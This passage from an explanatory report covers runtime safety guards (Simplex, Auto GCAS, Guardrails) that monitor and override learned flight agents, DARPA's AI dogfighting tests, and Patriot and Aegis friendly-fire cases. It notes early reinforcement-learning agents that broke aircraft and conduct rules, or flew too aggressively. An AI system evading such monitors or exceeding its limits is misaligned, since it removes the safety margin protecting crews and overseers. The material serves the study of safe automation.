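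Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest count of rescues, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an older count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. The F-35 has carried Auto GCAS since 2019, and the US Navy is to begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, Aviation Week reports.

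Auto GCAS depends on accurate position data. In December 2020 an F-16 pilot died in Michigan on a night training flight. The jet had lost satellite tracking data shortly after take-off, and the pilot decided to realign the navigation system in flight, according to Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha*. The U.S. Air Force Accident Investigation Board (2021) concluded that the pilot had become disoriented and failed to recover. It named fixation and the degraded GPS as contributing factors but did not list a fault in Auto GCAS as a cause. The case still points to a weakness in the general design, because a loss of GPS can distract the pilot and deprive Auto GCAS of position data at the same time.

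### The Simplex architecture

The pilot in this scheme does not have to be human. Engineers call the general version the Simplex architecture, which has a complex controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple backup controller, a monitor that detects approaching danger, and a switch that selects between the two controllers. In an F-16 with Auto GCAS, the pilot is the complex controller.

The switch has to act before the aircraft breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but which no brakes can stop in time. The guard must therefore keep the system in states from which the backup can still succeed, a smaller set than the states in which nothing has gone wrong yet.

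Suppose an aircraft is descending at 150 metres a second and would lose 400 metres during recovery. At 1,000 metres above flat ground, it has (1,000 − 400)/150 = 4 seconds before the recovery must begin. Until then, the complex controller can give any command that doesn't make the dive worse. By the 1.5-second standard, a recovery that began below 625 metres (400 + 1.5 × 150) would be late enough not to annoy the pilot, but it would have to begin by 400 metres.

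The 400 metres is a prediction of how much height the aircraft will lose while recovering. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second and descending at 150 is in a dive of about 37 degrees. If it takes 0.6 seconds to roll upright, it loses 90 metres before the pull begins. A 5g pull, less the part that offsets gravity, bends the flight path at about 40 metres per second squared, which gives a curve with a radius of 250²/40, or about 1,560 metres. Levelling out along that curve takes about another 310 metres of height. The height lost in the pull grows with the square of the speed, so at twice the speed and the same dive angle it would be four times as large. The guard therefore has to keep recalculating, with a margin for the time between calculations. If it checks ten times a second, the aircraft drops 15 metres between checks.

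In one version of the switching rule, the guard predicts where the complex controller's proposed command would put the aircraft a moment later, then simulates the backup manoeuvre from that point. If the simulated aircraft stays within all its limits and ends in a condition it can hold indefinitely, such as level flight at a safe height, the guard passes the command on. Otherwise the backup takes over. If a recovery is possible at the start, it stays possible, because the guard accepts only commands from which the aircraft can still recover. When it rejects a command, it can use the recovery it found at the previous check. This argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller works.

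That independence makes assurance much easier. Commercial aviation rules require some failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Showing this through trials alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, by the 3/p rule. With a guard, engineers verify the safety of a much simpler program, and they needn't repeat the work each time someone changes the complex controller. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a guard is meant to increase confidence in safety, and that the people who install it still need some confidence in the complex controller.

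The backup can also be unverified if the guard checks each recovery before relying on it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) does this in a simulation of several F-16s, with two controllers that cannot guarantee safety on their own. The backup is based on ACAS Xu. The guard keeps the last recovery that passed the check and uses it if the backup cannot produce a new one. The guard checks a whole recovery, which the proofs about ACAS Xu's neural networks do not cover.

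Several guards on one aircraft can conflict. For example, a climb away from the ground may lead into another aircraft or a closed area. Designers can have the system deal with the most urgent danger first, which keeps each guard simple but may mean breaking a less urgent limit. They can also build a single guard that looks for a manoeuvre satisfying every limit, though this is harder to do. Weber describes a system of this second type that combines Auto GCAS with a similar system for avoiding collisions between aircraft.

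### The X-62A: learned software in a real dogfight

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, chose it for Air Combat Evolution, a programme to find out whether pilots could trust AI in a dogfight. The programme's software "agents" were narrow systems trained to fly and fight, and they didn't use a language model.

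Developers trained the agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation and receives a numerical reward for good results. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents learned from "billions" of simulations instead of records of human engagements. In *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI, one of the developers, describes a league in which the best agents met increasingly capable opponents in millions of simulated dogfights a day.

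An early agent beat a human pilot in all five of their simulated fights, but Defense News (2024) reported that it had not yet learned the rules that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft, or those on training conduct and weapons zones. DARPA's teams then trained the agents to follow such rules and tested whether they did. The Pentagon's requirements, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), included staying within the aircraft's limits, avoiding collisions, respecting weapons zones and firing only along a clear path. The Pentagon said this work was done "in advance of formal verification methods", so the agents' compliance depended on training and tests.

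The aircraft's own "safety trips", which engineers proved in the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits, The Air Current reports. When the aircraft approaches a limit, they disconnect the experimental software, stabilise the aircraft and give control to a human safety pilot. The team left this system unchanged when it installed the AI. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said no test was riskier than normal F-16 flying.

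The trips also made the work faster. In December 2022 the X-62A made 12 flights under AI control, some with dogfighting agents and others with agents built for longer-range fights. Crews could switch between programs in minutes and fly a revised agent within hours, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). That is nearly 5,000 lines per flight, which would be very hard to sustain if the whole system had to be certified again after each change. The Pentagon says the 21 flights took place between December 2022 and September 2023, while Air & Space Forces Magazine says they all took place before the dogfights.

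Test flights exposed mistakes that the simulations had missed. Shield AI's agent was too aggressive when closing in for a gun shot, which made the engagements hard to manage. Test pilots suggested a rule of thumb linking closing speed to range, which nobody had thought to write down before the flights. Engineers added it to the training, and later flights were safer and more precise.

In September 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A against an F-16 with a human pilot. They began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and then met the F-16 nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, the two aircraft were just over a second apart. A safety pilot could hardly have prevented a collision in that time, so protection had to come earlier, from the agents' training and from strict rules for calling off a fight. Shield AI gives two of these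 rules: the jet could not go below 10,000 feet or come within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the agents behaved acceptably in those fights, but it covers only the pilots' switch, not the automatic trips. The sample is also small. Even if each of the 21 flights had been a separate faultless trial, the 3/p rule would rule out only failure rates above about one in seven.

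DARPA did not disclose who won. Its programme manager, Ryan Hefron, said the result was classified and that asking who won missed much of what the tests had achieved, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Shield AI says its targets for deciding whether an agent was ready to fly were winning more than 90% of offensive fights and losing fewer than 10% of defensive ones. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said after a DARPA briefing that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He did not specify whether he meant the live flights or the simulations.

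Kendall's explanation was speed. The best human pilot takes a few tenths of a second to react, and Kendall thought that anyone who tried to intervene in the AI's decisions would lose the fight. If he is right, a person supervising an armed aircraft in combat has even less control than the X-62A's safety pilots had. Safety would then depend mostly on the guard, which can react as fast as the software it monitors.

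### From one test aircraft to drone wingmen

The X-62A fought under favourable conditions. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that it did not use real-world sensors or face a contested environment or an uncooperative adversary. Some of these conditions are changing. The Aviationist (2026) reports that Raytheon announced a contract in December 2025 to give the aircraft a radar, and that Lockheed Martin has since used the aircraft to test AI that evades missiles.

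The Air Force has also moved its tests to more ordinary jets. Its VENOM programme has modified six F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The modifications include software control of the thrust as well as the flight surfaces, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the aircraft made their first check flights in June 2026 and that an AI agent flew one about a month later. A human pilot handled the take-off and stayed ready to take over.

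DARPA (2026) explains that the jets' core software is unchanged and that the pilot uses a switch to change between human and AI control. This makes it easier to use standard aircraft for the tests. The setup does not show that the AI is ready for combat. James Valpiani, then the DARPA programme manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in war.

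VENOM matters more for coordination than the X-62A dogfights did, because the AI in those fights controlled only one aircraft. Engineers have already simulated two-against-two fights within and beyond visual range. Under its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, DARPA plans to test several agents in live flight on VENOM jets, and aims to let a human pilot direct a team of unmanned aircraft. In terms of the brigade example, the AI would allocate targets and do some planning as well as avoid collisions.

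The Air Force wants such teams for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that will fly as wingmen to crewed fighters. In 2024 it expected to field more than a thousand of them within a decade. It is still choosing designs for the second batch; up to six could go forward, and the current concept phase could end by May 2027 (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead*). Kendall has said the X-62A's success contributed to the decision to pursue these drones. But a wingman drone has no safety pilot to take over after a trip, so its backup has to finish the recovery alone or keep the aircraft safe until someone on another aircraft or on the ground can respond.

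### Limits that a guard can measure

In September 2024 the Test Pilot School tested a guard called Guardrails on the X-62A, with a human pilot who tried to break its limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 tests over five flights. The guard needs a model of how the aircraft moves, a backup manoeuvre (here a level 180-degree turn), and a safety function h that is positive while the aircraft is within its limits. For a minimum altitude, h is the current altitude minus the minimum. If there are several limits, the guard uses the smallest margin.

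Guardrails blends the two sets of commands, where a Simplex guard would switch abruptly from one to the other:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βm)

Here m is the smallest margin the aircraft would have if it flew the backup manoeuvre from now on, and β sets how early the guard intervenes. When βm is 3, λ is about 0.05 and the pilot has nearly full control. When βm is 0.7, the pilot and the backup have about equal weight. When the margin reaches zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

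In one test the pilot tried to fly above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and below a floor of 18,700 feet, but the guard kept the aircraft between them. The aircraft bounced gently near the limits because λ rose and fell as the pilot pushed against them. The guard also kept the aircraft out of a closed area when the pilot tried to turn into it. The aircraft did exceed its acceleration limit by fractions of a g, because the guard's model simplified how the aircraft responds to commands. The mathematical guarantee applies to the model, so the real aircraft needs some extra margin. These flights also do not show how a guard would perform with a learned agent in the air. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related guard that supervised a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

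An aircraft can measure its altitude, position and acceleration. Some rules about weapons also depend on things it can measure. A guard can block a shot outside a permitted zone, or one that would pass too close to an aircraft whose position is known. On a test range, where the team controls who is flying, such rules may be enough to protect everyone.

The guard cannot evaluate the rule "Do not hit friendly forces" without information about who is friendly. No sensor measures this directly, so a system has to infer it from radio codes, flight paths, reports and other signs, any of which may be missing or wrong. Formal verification could prove that a guard never permits a shot at a target labelled "friendly", but that proof would not rule out a shot at a friendly aircraft mislabelled "hostile".

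The backup action is also a problem. Pulling up is nearly always the right response to the ground, but holding fire protects a misidentified friend and may let a real missile through. Hobbs and colleagues describe layered designs with guards at several levels, from the stability of the aircraft up to the tasks a mission planner assigns. The lower-level guards can use physical measurements. A guard on the choice of targets depends on an identification made by a person or another system, which can be wrong, as when Patriot crews and their software misidentified friendly aircraft in 2003.

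## Air defence systems that fired on friendly aircraft

The Patriot is a ground-based US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, a control station for the crew and several launchers, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any harm. Patriots also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

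Patriot's narrow software tracks objects, classifies them and launches missiles at them according to rules that engineers wrote. Investigators and scholars have variously blamed its friendly-fire incidents on those rules, the crews, the identification equipment and the way the Army bought the system. The cause matters here because a broader and more capable system would remove only some of these faults.

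### Logic borrowed from a different fight

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on air defence for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the Patriot system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies objects but launches only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it launches unless an operator stops it.

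An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode's rules came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once someone authorised it to start, the computer ran most of the battle. That was reasonable because there would be little at that altitude except incoming warheads, and a country under nuclear attack would accept a high risk of error. Patriot operates much lower, in airspace shared with friendly aircraft, so it has far more chances to misclassify something.

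Hawley mainly objects that the automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement without switching the mode off. He also calls the rules brittle because they sorted every object into a definite class and left ambiguous cases to people who might not have the time or skill to resolve them. Army studies raised similar concerns before Patriot entered service in 1984, and the first instructions to crews were not to use automatic mode.

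Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to work through each step of an engagement, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to fight Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley heard of several near-misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down, and the Army ended the war confident in automatic mode. It then gave crews less training and assigned less experienced soldiers to them.

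Patriot had also failed to intercept a real threat during the Gulf War, when a Scud hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that a timing error in the software grew worse the longer the computer ran, until the system could no longer track missiles precisely. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer running for so long. The software was reliable only if crews restarted the computer regularly, and they did not know this.

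### The Tornado

In 2003 Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

On 23 March a Patriot's computer classified a returning Royal Air Force Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The British inquiry, which Ding quotes, found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They fired and killed both men aboard the Tornado. The rules in force permitted the crew to fire in self-defence against the missile the computer had reported.

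Testers had already seen Patriot misclassify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles. According to Ding, who draws on the defence analyst Paul Scharre, nobody had corrected the fault or included it in operators' training. The crew therefore had a minute to question a classification they had no particular reason to doubt.

A second safeguard should have been identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radar station sends a coded radio query and a friendly aircraft's transponder sends back a coded reply. The version then in use, Mode IV, often failed. A missing reply is also ambiguous, because the aircraft could be an enemy or a friendly one with a broken transponder. Pilots knew that Patriot radars often locked on to them. Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery, destroying equipment but hurting nobody.

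### The order to make the launchers ready

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby, a setting designed for another purpose. The computer could still track and select targets automatically, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status. Leaving automatic mode would also have allowed a second look, but it would have made ballistic missiles harder to stop.

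About a week later, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. Ding adds that when Patriot radars were close together and tracking the same aircraft, their pulses could produce such "ghost tracks".

The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the batteries should prepare to engage and wait. But the batteries were in automatic mode and already had a target, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

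The missile was a PAC-3, a newer type that destroys its target by hitting it and switches on its own radar seeker for the final approach. The seeker found a Navy F/A-18 instead of the ballistic missile that the false track had indicated, and the pilot died. Hawley doubts that the Patriot crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, and the sequence of events supports that view. The officer gave an order that would have been safe in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it caused a launcher to fire as soon as it became ready, and nothing in the system intervened. The software could have displayed a warning that this would happen or required a separate confirmation, and neither would have required a program that understood what the officer meant.

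The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence. They could engage only with specific permission, which is usually impractical to get when a ballistic missile may arrive within minutes. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles at them. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions still applied.

### Three shortfalls in a successful defence

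The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Other sensors confirmed eight of the nine interceptions, and the board judged the ninth a probable success. The Iraqi missiles were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds had, which made them easier targets. But they had a short range, and commanders wanted to hit them at high altitude in case they carried chemical weapons.

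The board identified three shortfalls behind the incidents with friendly aircraft, but warned that the data were often too poor to establish exact causes. Mode IV had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had ever found the resolve to fix it. It recommended repairing the equipment and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft.

The air defence network also lacked the communication links and software that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Navy ships needed to routinely exchange data and match their tracks, so they had no shared picture. Officials tended to assume that these exchanges were taking place. A battery could be "very much alone", connected mainly to its battalion headquarters, and sometimes even that connection was weak.

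The board also criticised the way the Army ran Patriot. The Army used largely automatic procedures and trained operators to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq the crews faced nine ballistic missiles over 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (individual flights). The board wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

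### Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties

Patriot's record looks very good per sortie but rather bad per engagement. It mistakenly shot down two aircraft in 41,000 friendly sorties, or about one in 20,000. But it made only 11 engagements, nine of missiles and two of friendly aircraft, so 18% of its engagements were mistakes. Pilots can use the rate per sortie to judge how risky it is to fly, but commanders deciding how far to trust a launch need the rate per engagement.

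The figures are so far apart because enemy missiles were rare. Suppose that the system engages every enemy missile and that each friendly sortie has a probability f of triggering a mistaken engagement. With M missiles and N friendly sorties, the expected share of engagements that are correct is roughly

M / (M + N × f)

With 9 missiles, 41,000 sorties and f = 1/20,500, this gives 9/11, or 82%. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles during the same period and f had stayed the same, the share would have been 900/902, or 99.8%, even though the software was no better. Safeguard's designers expected many warheads and almost no friendly traffic, so they could tolerate an error rate that was too high in Iraq.

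For 99% of engagements to be correct in the conditions of 2003, f would have to fall to about one in 451,000, 22 times lower than the observed rate. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 1.35 million friendly flights without a mistaken engagement, 33 times as many as the coalition flew in the war. Testers would have to simulate most of these flights.

Two events are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval for a count of two runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so the underlying rate could have been anywhere from one in 170,000 sorties to one in 5,700.

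Sorties are a crude denominator for the error rate because many flights never came within range of a Patriot, while others passed several batteries that each observed them repeatedly. The Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations in the millions, given about 60 batteries, so the error rate per observation is far lower than one in 20,000. The F/A-18 loss began with a false track, not a misclassified aircraft, and the frequency of false tracks probably depends more on how many radars overlap than on how many aircraft fly. Sources also differ on the number of engagements. Ding counts 12, apparently including the encounter with the F-16, and so calculates a friendly-fire share of 25%.

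Even with these corrections, rare errors can cause a large share of launches when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

### Why more operator control may not help

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, but Hawley doubts that people can exercise it. After the shootdowns, the general in charge at the Army's air defence school asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that nobody can do this reliably, and that when the machine fails, operators need time to work out what is happening before they can act.

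Hawley argues that a poorly trained crew turns a supervised system into a fully automatic one, regardless of the rules. US missile defence policy has long called for "positive human control", but Hawley says that nobody has clearly defined it and that in practice it can mean little more than having someone in the seat. Before 2003, Patriot training emphasised rote drills. Crews trained this way could be as brittle as the software, failing in the same unusual situations.

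Hawley says that an unpublished paper from 1992 had warned the Army of all this, and that a technical specialist on the Army's investigation later said it had predicted everything that happened. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the laboratory published the paper only in 2005, after the shootdowns. But testers had found the misclassifications before the war, which independently shows that at least part of the danger was known.

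The Army added oversight to the chain of decisions that leads to a launch, and it now teaches operators to question the system's classifications. But it did not substantially lengthen the training, and it still moves soldiers to other jobs before they become fully proficient. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of later software, especially when the tests departed from their script.

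Hawley accepts automatic mode in some situations. In a mass missile attack, operators who checked every target would be overwhelmed, so too little trust in automation can be as dangerous as too much. The right amount of automation therefore depends on the ratio of enemy to friendly objects, which can change within a day. Patriot did not monitor this ratio, so commanders had to notice when the situation differed from the one automatic mode was designed for. In 2003, they noticed only after the Tornado was shot down.

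Ding puts less emphasis on the crews, arguing that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer because the IFF equipment was so unreliable. Ding blames the Pentagon's usual way of buying software, in which contractors build to a fixed list of requirements and operators try the product only near the end, when major changes are too expensive. This explains well why known faults persisted, such as the confusion between aircraft and anti-radiation missiles. It explains the ghost tracks less well, and Ding accepts that developers would have struggled to foresee them. Hawley criticises the same buying process, so the two disagree mainly about how much difference better training could have made.

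### How the Navy used Aegis

Aegis, the Navy's counterpart to Patriot, combines radar, computers and missiles to protect warships. It can automate an engagement from tracking to firing, but the crew made the decision to fire in both of the shootdowns for which detailed accounts exist. The Navy left that decision with the ship's captain, whereas the Army had made its Patriot crews responsible for stopping a machine that was about to fire. The captain's team in the combat information centre was supposed to assemble the evidence and challenge mistakes.

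That arrangement failed on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on radar. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner leaving an airport would, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

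Ding traces this partly to the display, which showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor, had served on warships in Vietnam and had argued in the 1970s for displaying the rate of change. A later reconstruction suggests that Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing far away. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have heard that the aircraft was descending, which was true of the Navy aircraft.

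The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong answer from their software, while the crew of the Vincennes acted on a wrong answer even though their software had the right one. A rule that people should trust the machine less would have helped the Patriot crew but made things worse on the Vincennes.

Hawley lists organisations that keep unusually safe records with dangerous technology, including nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, and says that Patriot units don't belong on the list. The teams that run Aegis are a different community from the ones Hawley names, so the list doesn't show that the Navy has a better safety culture overall. The officer in charge of tactics on the Vincennes was reportedly uncomfortable with computers and stuck notes on the screen, which counts against that conclusion, as does a more recent case.

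### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two crew members of the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second jet's crew used their afterburners to outrun the other missile, which passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. Both crews survived. The Navy released its investigation report a year later.

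The carrier had just launched its first strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the area, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crews expected. The Gettysburg was responsible for the whole group's air defence. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and took no part in planning that day's strikes.

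Two systems that should have shown which aircraft were friendly had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, went down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times. The ship's IFF equipment sometimes displayed old replies, failed to show replies in Mode 5 (the successor to Mode IV), or did not match replies to tracks from other sensors. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift took over in the combat information centre while the jets were returning, and that its operators did not know the IFF was faulty.

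Other sources of information were also weak. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagement. The radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar. Operators on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. They labelled the two jets "unknown", and then the crew identified the first as a Houthi cruise missile.

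An unreported IFF fault can make an operator wrongly confident that a contact is hostile. Suppose that, before anyone checks IFF, a contact is ten times as likely to be a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile. Suppose also that a working system fails to get a reply from one friendly aircraft in 100, and that enemy missiles never reply. A missing reply is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, so it changes the odds from 10 to 1 in favour of friendly to 10 to 1 in favour of hostile. If the ship's equipment is broken and shows no replies at all, a missing reply gives no information, and the odds remain 10 to 1 in favour of friendly. An operator who did not know about the fault would be 91% sure the contact was hostile when the correct figure was 9%.

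The numbers are invented, but the investigation describes this kind of error. It found that the crew acted on an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. This is a form of automation bias, in which people trust a system as much when it reports nothing as when it reports something.

The carrier's staff first realised something was wrong when the group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on what others had taken for a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the officer in charge of the staff's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire. TWZ reports that the Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The delay did not cause the loss of the first jet, because the ship fired both missiles within about a minute. But the crew had also targeted a third Super Hornet,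 which remained at risk while nobody told the ship to stop.

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available, and that action at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. That summary does not mention the equipment, but Navy officers told reporters that the IFF fault affected Aegis ships generally and that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident.

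The Army and the Navy made some of the same mistakes, although the Army let the Patriot fire automatically and the Navy kept a person in charge of firing. A Patriot battery in 2003 and the Gettysburg in 2024 both had poor links to the forces around them, IFF that often failed, and crews that did not know which of their systems to doubt. In 2003, once a launcher became ready, the Patriot's operators could only have aborted the missile in flight. The Gettysburg's team had a chance to reconsider before each launch, but it did not have the information or the habits to use that chance.

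### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Early on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by the US military command for the Middle East, said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down the fighters during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

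Many people at first assumed that a ground-based missile system had shot down the three US F-15Es. Within two days, unnamed sources pointed to a pilot instead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was suspected, and TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relayed a Wall Street Journal account that a single jet fired three missiles and hit all three aircraft. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, calls that account uncorroborated. In June, Iranian pilots said on state television that their low-level raid on a US base in Kuwait had caused the confusion, a claim that serves Iran.

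No official finding on the cause had appeared by autumn. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still lists the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses and gives no explanation beyond CENTCOM's statement in March.

If a pilot did fire, several safeguards failed. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots normally query the other aircraft's transponder and, if no friendly code comes back, fly close enough to identify it by sight. Even an aircraft that doesn't answer is not a legitimate target unless it shows hostile intent. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their transponders switched on. Kuwaiti forces were tense because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before.

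A US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, after Iranian forces had launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment is that the crash resulted from "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Nobody has said publicly whether a weapon hit the F-16, or what part people and software played in the targeting. A full investigation is under way.

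Neither case is strong evidence until investigators publish their findings. If the preliminary accounts are correct, though, misidentification is still fairly common among aircrews, even though they understand far more about the wider war than Patriot's software took into account.

### Whether a broader system would have held its fire

One can read the Patriot case as proof that narrow software fails when conditions change. The automatic mode's rules came from a system designed to face many incoming warheads, but the Army used them where many friendly aircraft were flying. On this reading, air defence needs software that can recognise an unfamiliar situation and reason about it, which is the appeal of a general-purpose model.

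The history supports the diagnosis better than the remedy. Commanders knew without a more intelligent computer that coalition aircraft outnumbered Iraqi missiles by thousands to one, and Patriot already had a semi-automatic mode. They lacked a good way to keep automatic protection against ballistic missiles while requiring human approval for everything else. That calls for finer controls in narrow software, such as separate settings for each type of target and a protected corridor for returning aircraft. A corridor would not have saved the F/A-18, because the computer was targeting a missile that didn't exist, but requiring a second radar to confirm a track before launch might have.

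Most of the evidence fits the opposing view, which is that identification, data links and training failed, and that a general-purpose model would inherit all three problems. A more capable program in the Patriot's control station would have received the same false track from the same radars, with no data from other sensors to check it against. On the Gettysburg, the same IFF replies would have been missing, and without information about the fault, the program could have reached the same conclusion as the operators.

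But this view leaves out available information that nobody combined. The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have identified the Super Hornets as friendly. The carrier was recovering aircraft, so its staff had reason to expect jets on that approach. Other people knew that the IFF was faulty, and a pilot was on the radio asking the ship to stop. These facts were scattered among displays, conversations and people on two ships. Narrow software handles radar tracks well but has difficulty with informal speech, such as a remark made at a change of shift. A program that could follow speech and written reports as well as radar tracks might have connected the facts, much as Ramos hoped that software would alert a platoon leader to contradictions between reports.

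Part of this task is still narrow. A ship knows the positions of some friendly aircraft from other sources, so a simple monitor could raise an alarm when their IFF replies stop appearing. The monitor could also keep a friendly label on an aircraft the ship has tracked continuously since take-off, unless new evidence contradicts it. Neither function requires a language model, and engineers could test both thoroughly.

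The argument for a general-purpose model is therefore strongest where it advises the crew and cannot launch. A model with authority to fire would face the same base-rate problem as existing systems. In a war like that of 2003, it could wrongly engage only around one in several hundred thousand friendly flights if 99% of its engagements were to be correct. Testers would also find it harder to choose representative trials for a model that responds to speech, text and images as well as radar. An adviser's mistakes would do less harm, but if it wrongly urged a crew to hold fire, an incoming missile might get through. The missile that Patriot failed to intercept at Dhahran killed 28 people.

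## Matching weapons to targets and the Air Force planning experiments

A crew that knows exactly what is attacking it still has to decide which missile to fire at which attacker. Mathematicians call this the weapon-target assignment problem. It is purely a problem of allocating resources, the second of the four levels of coordination, and computers now solve it very well. Planning an air operation involves many more decisions, and the US Air Force has been testing whether separate programs can help make them one at a time.

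### The assignment problem

One line states the problem:

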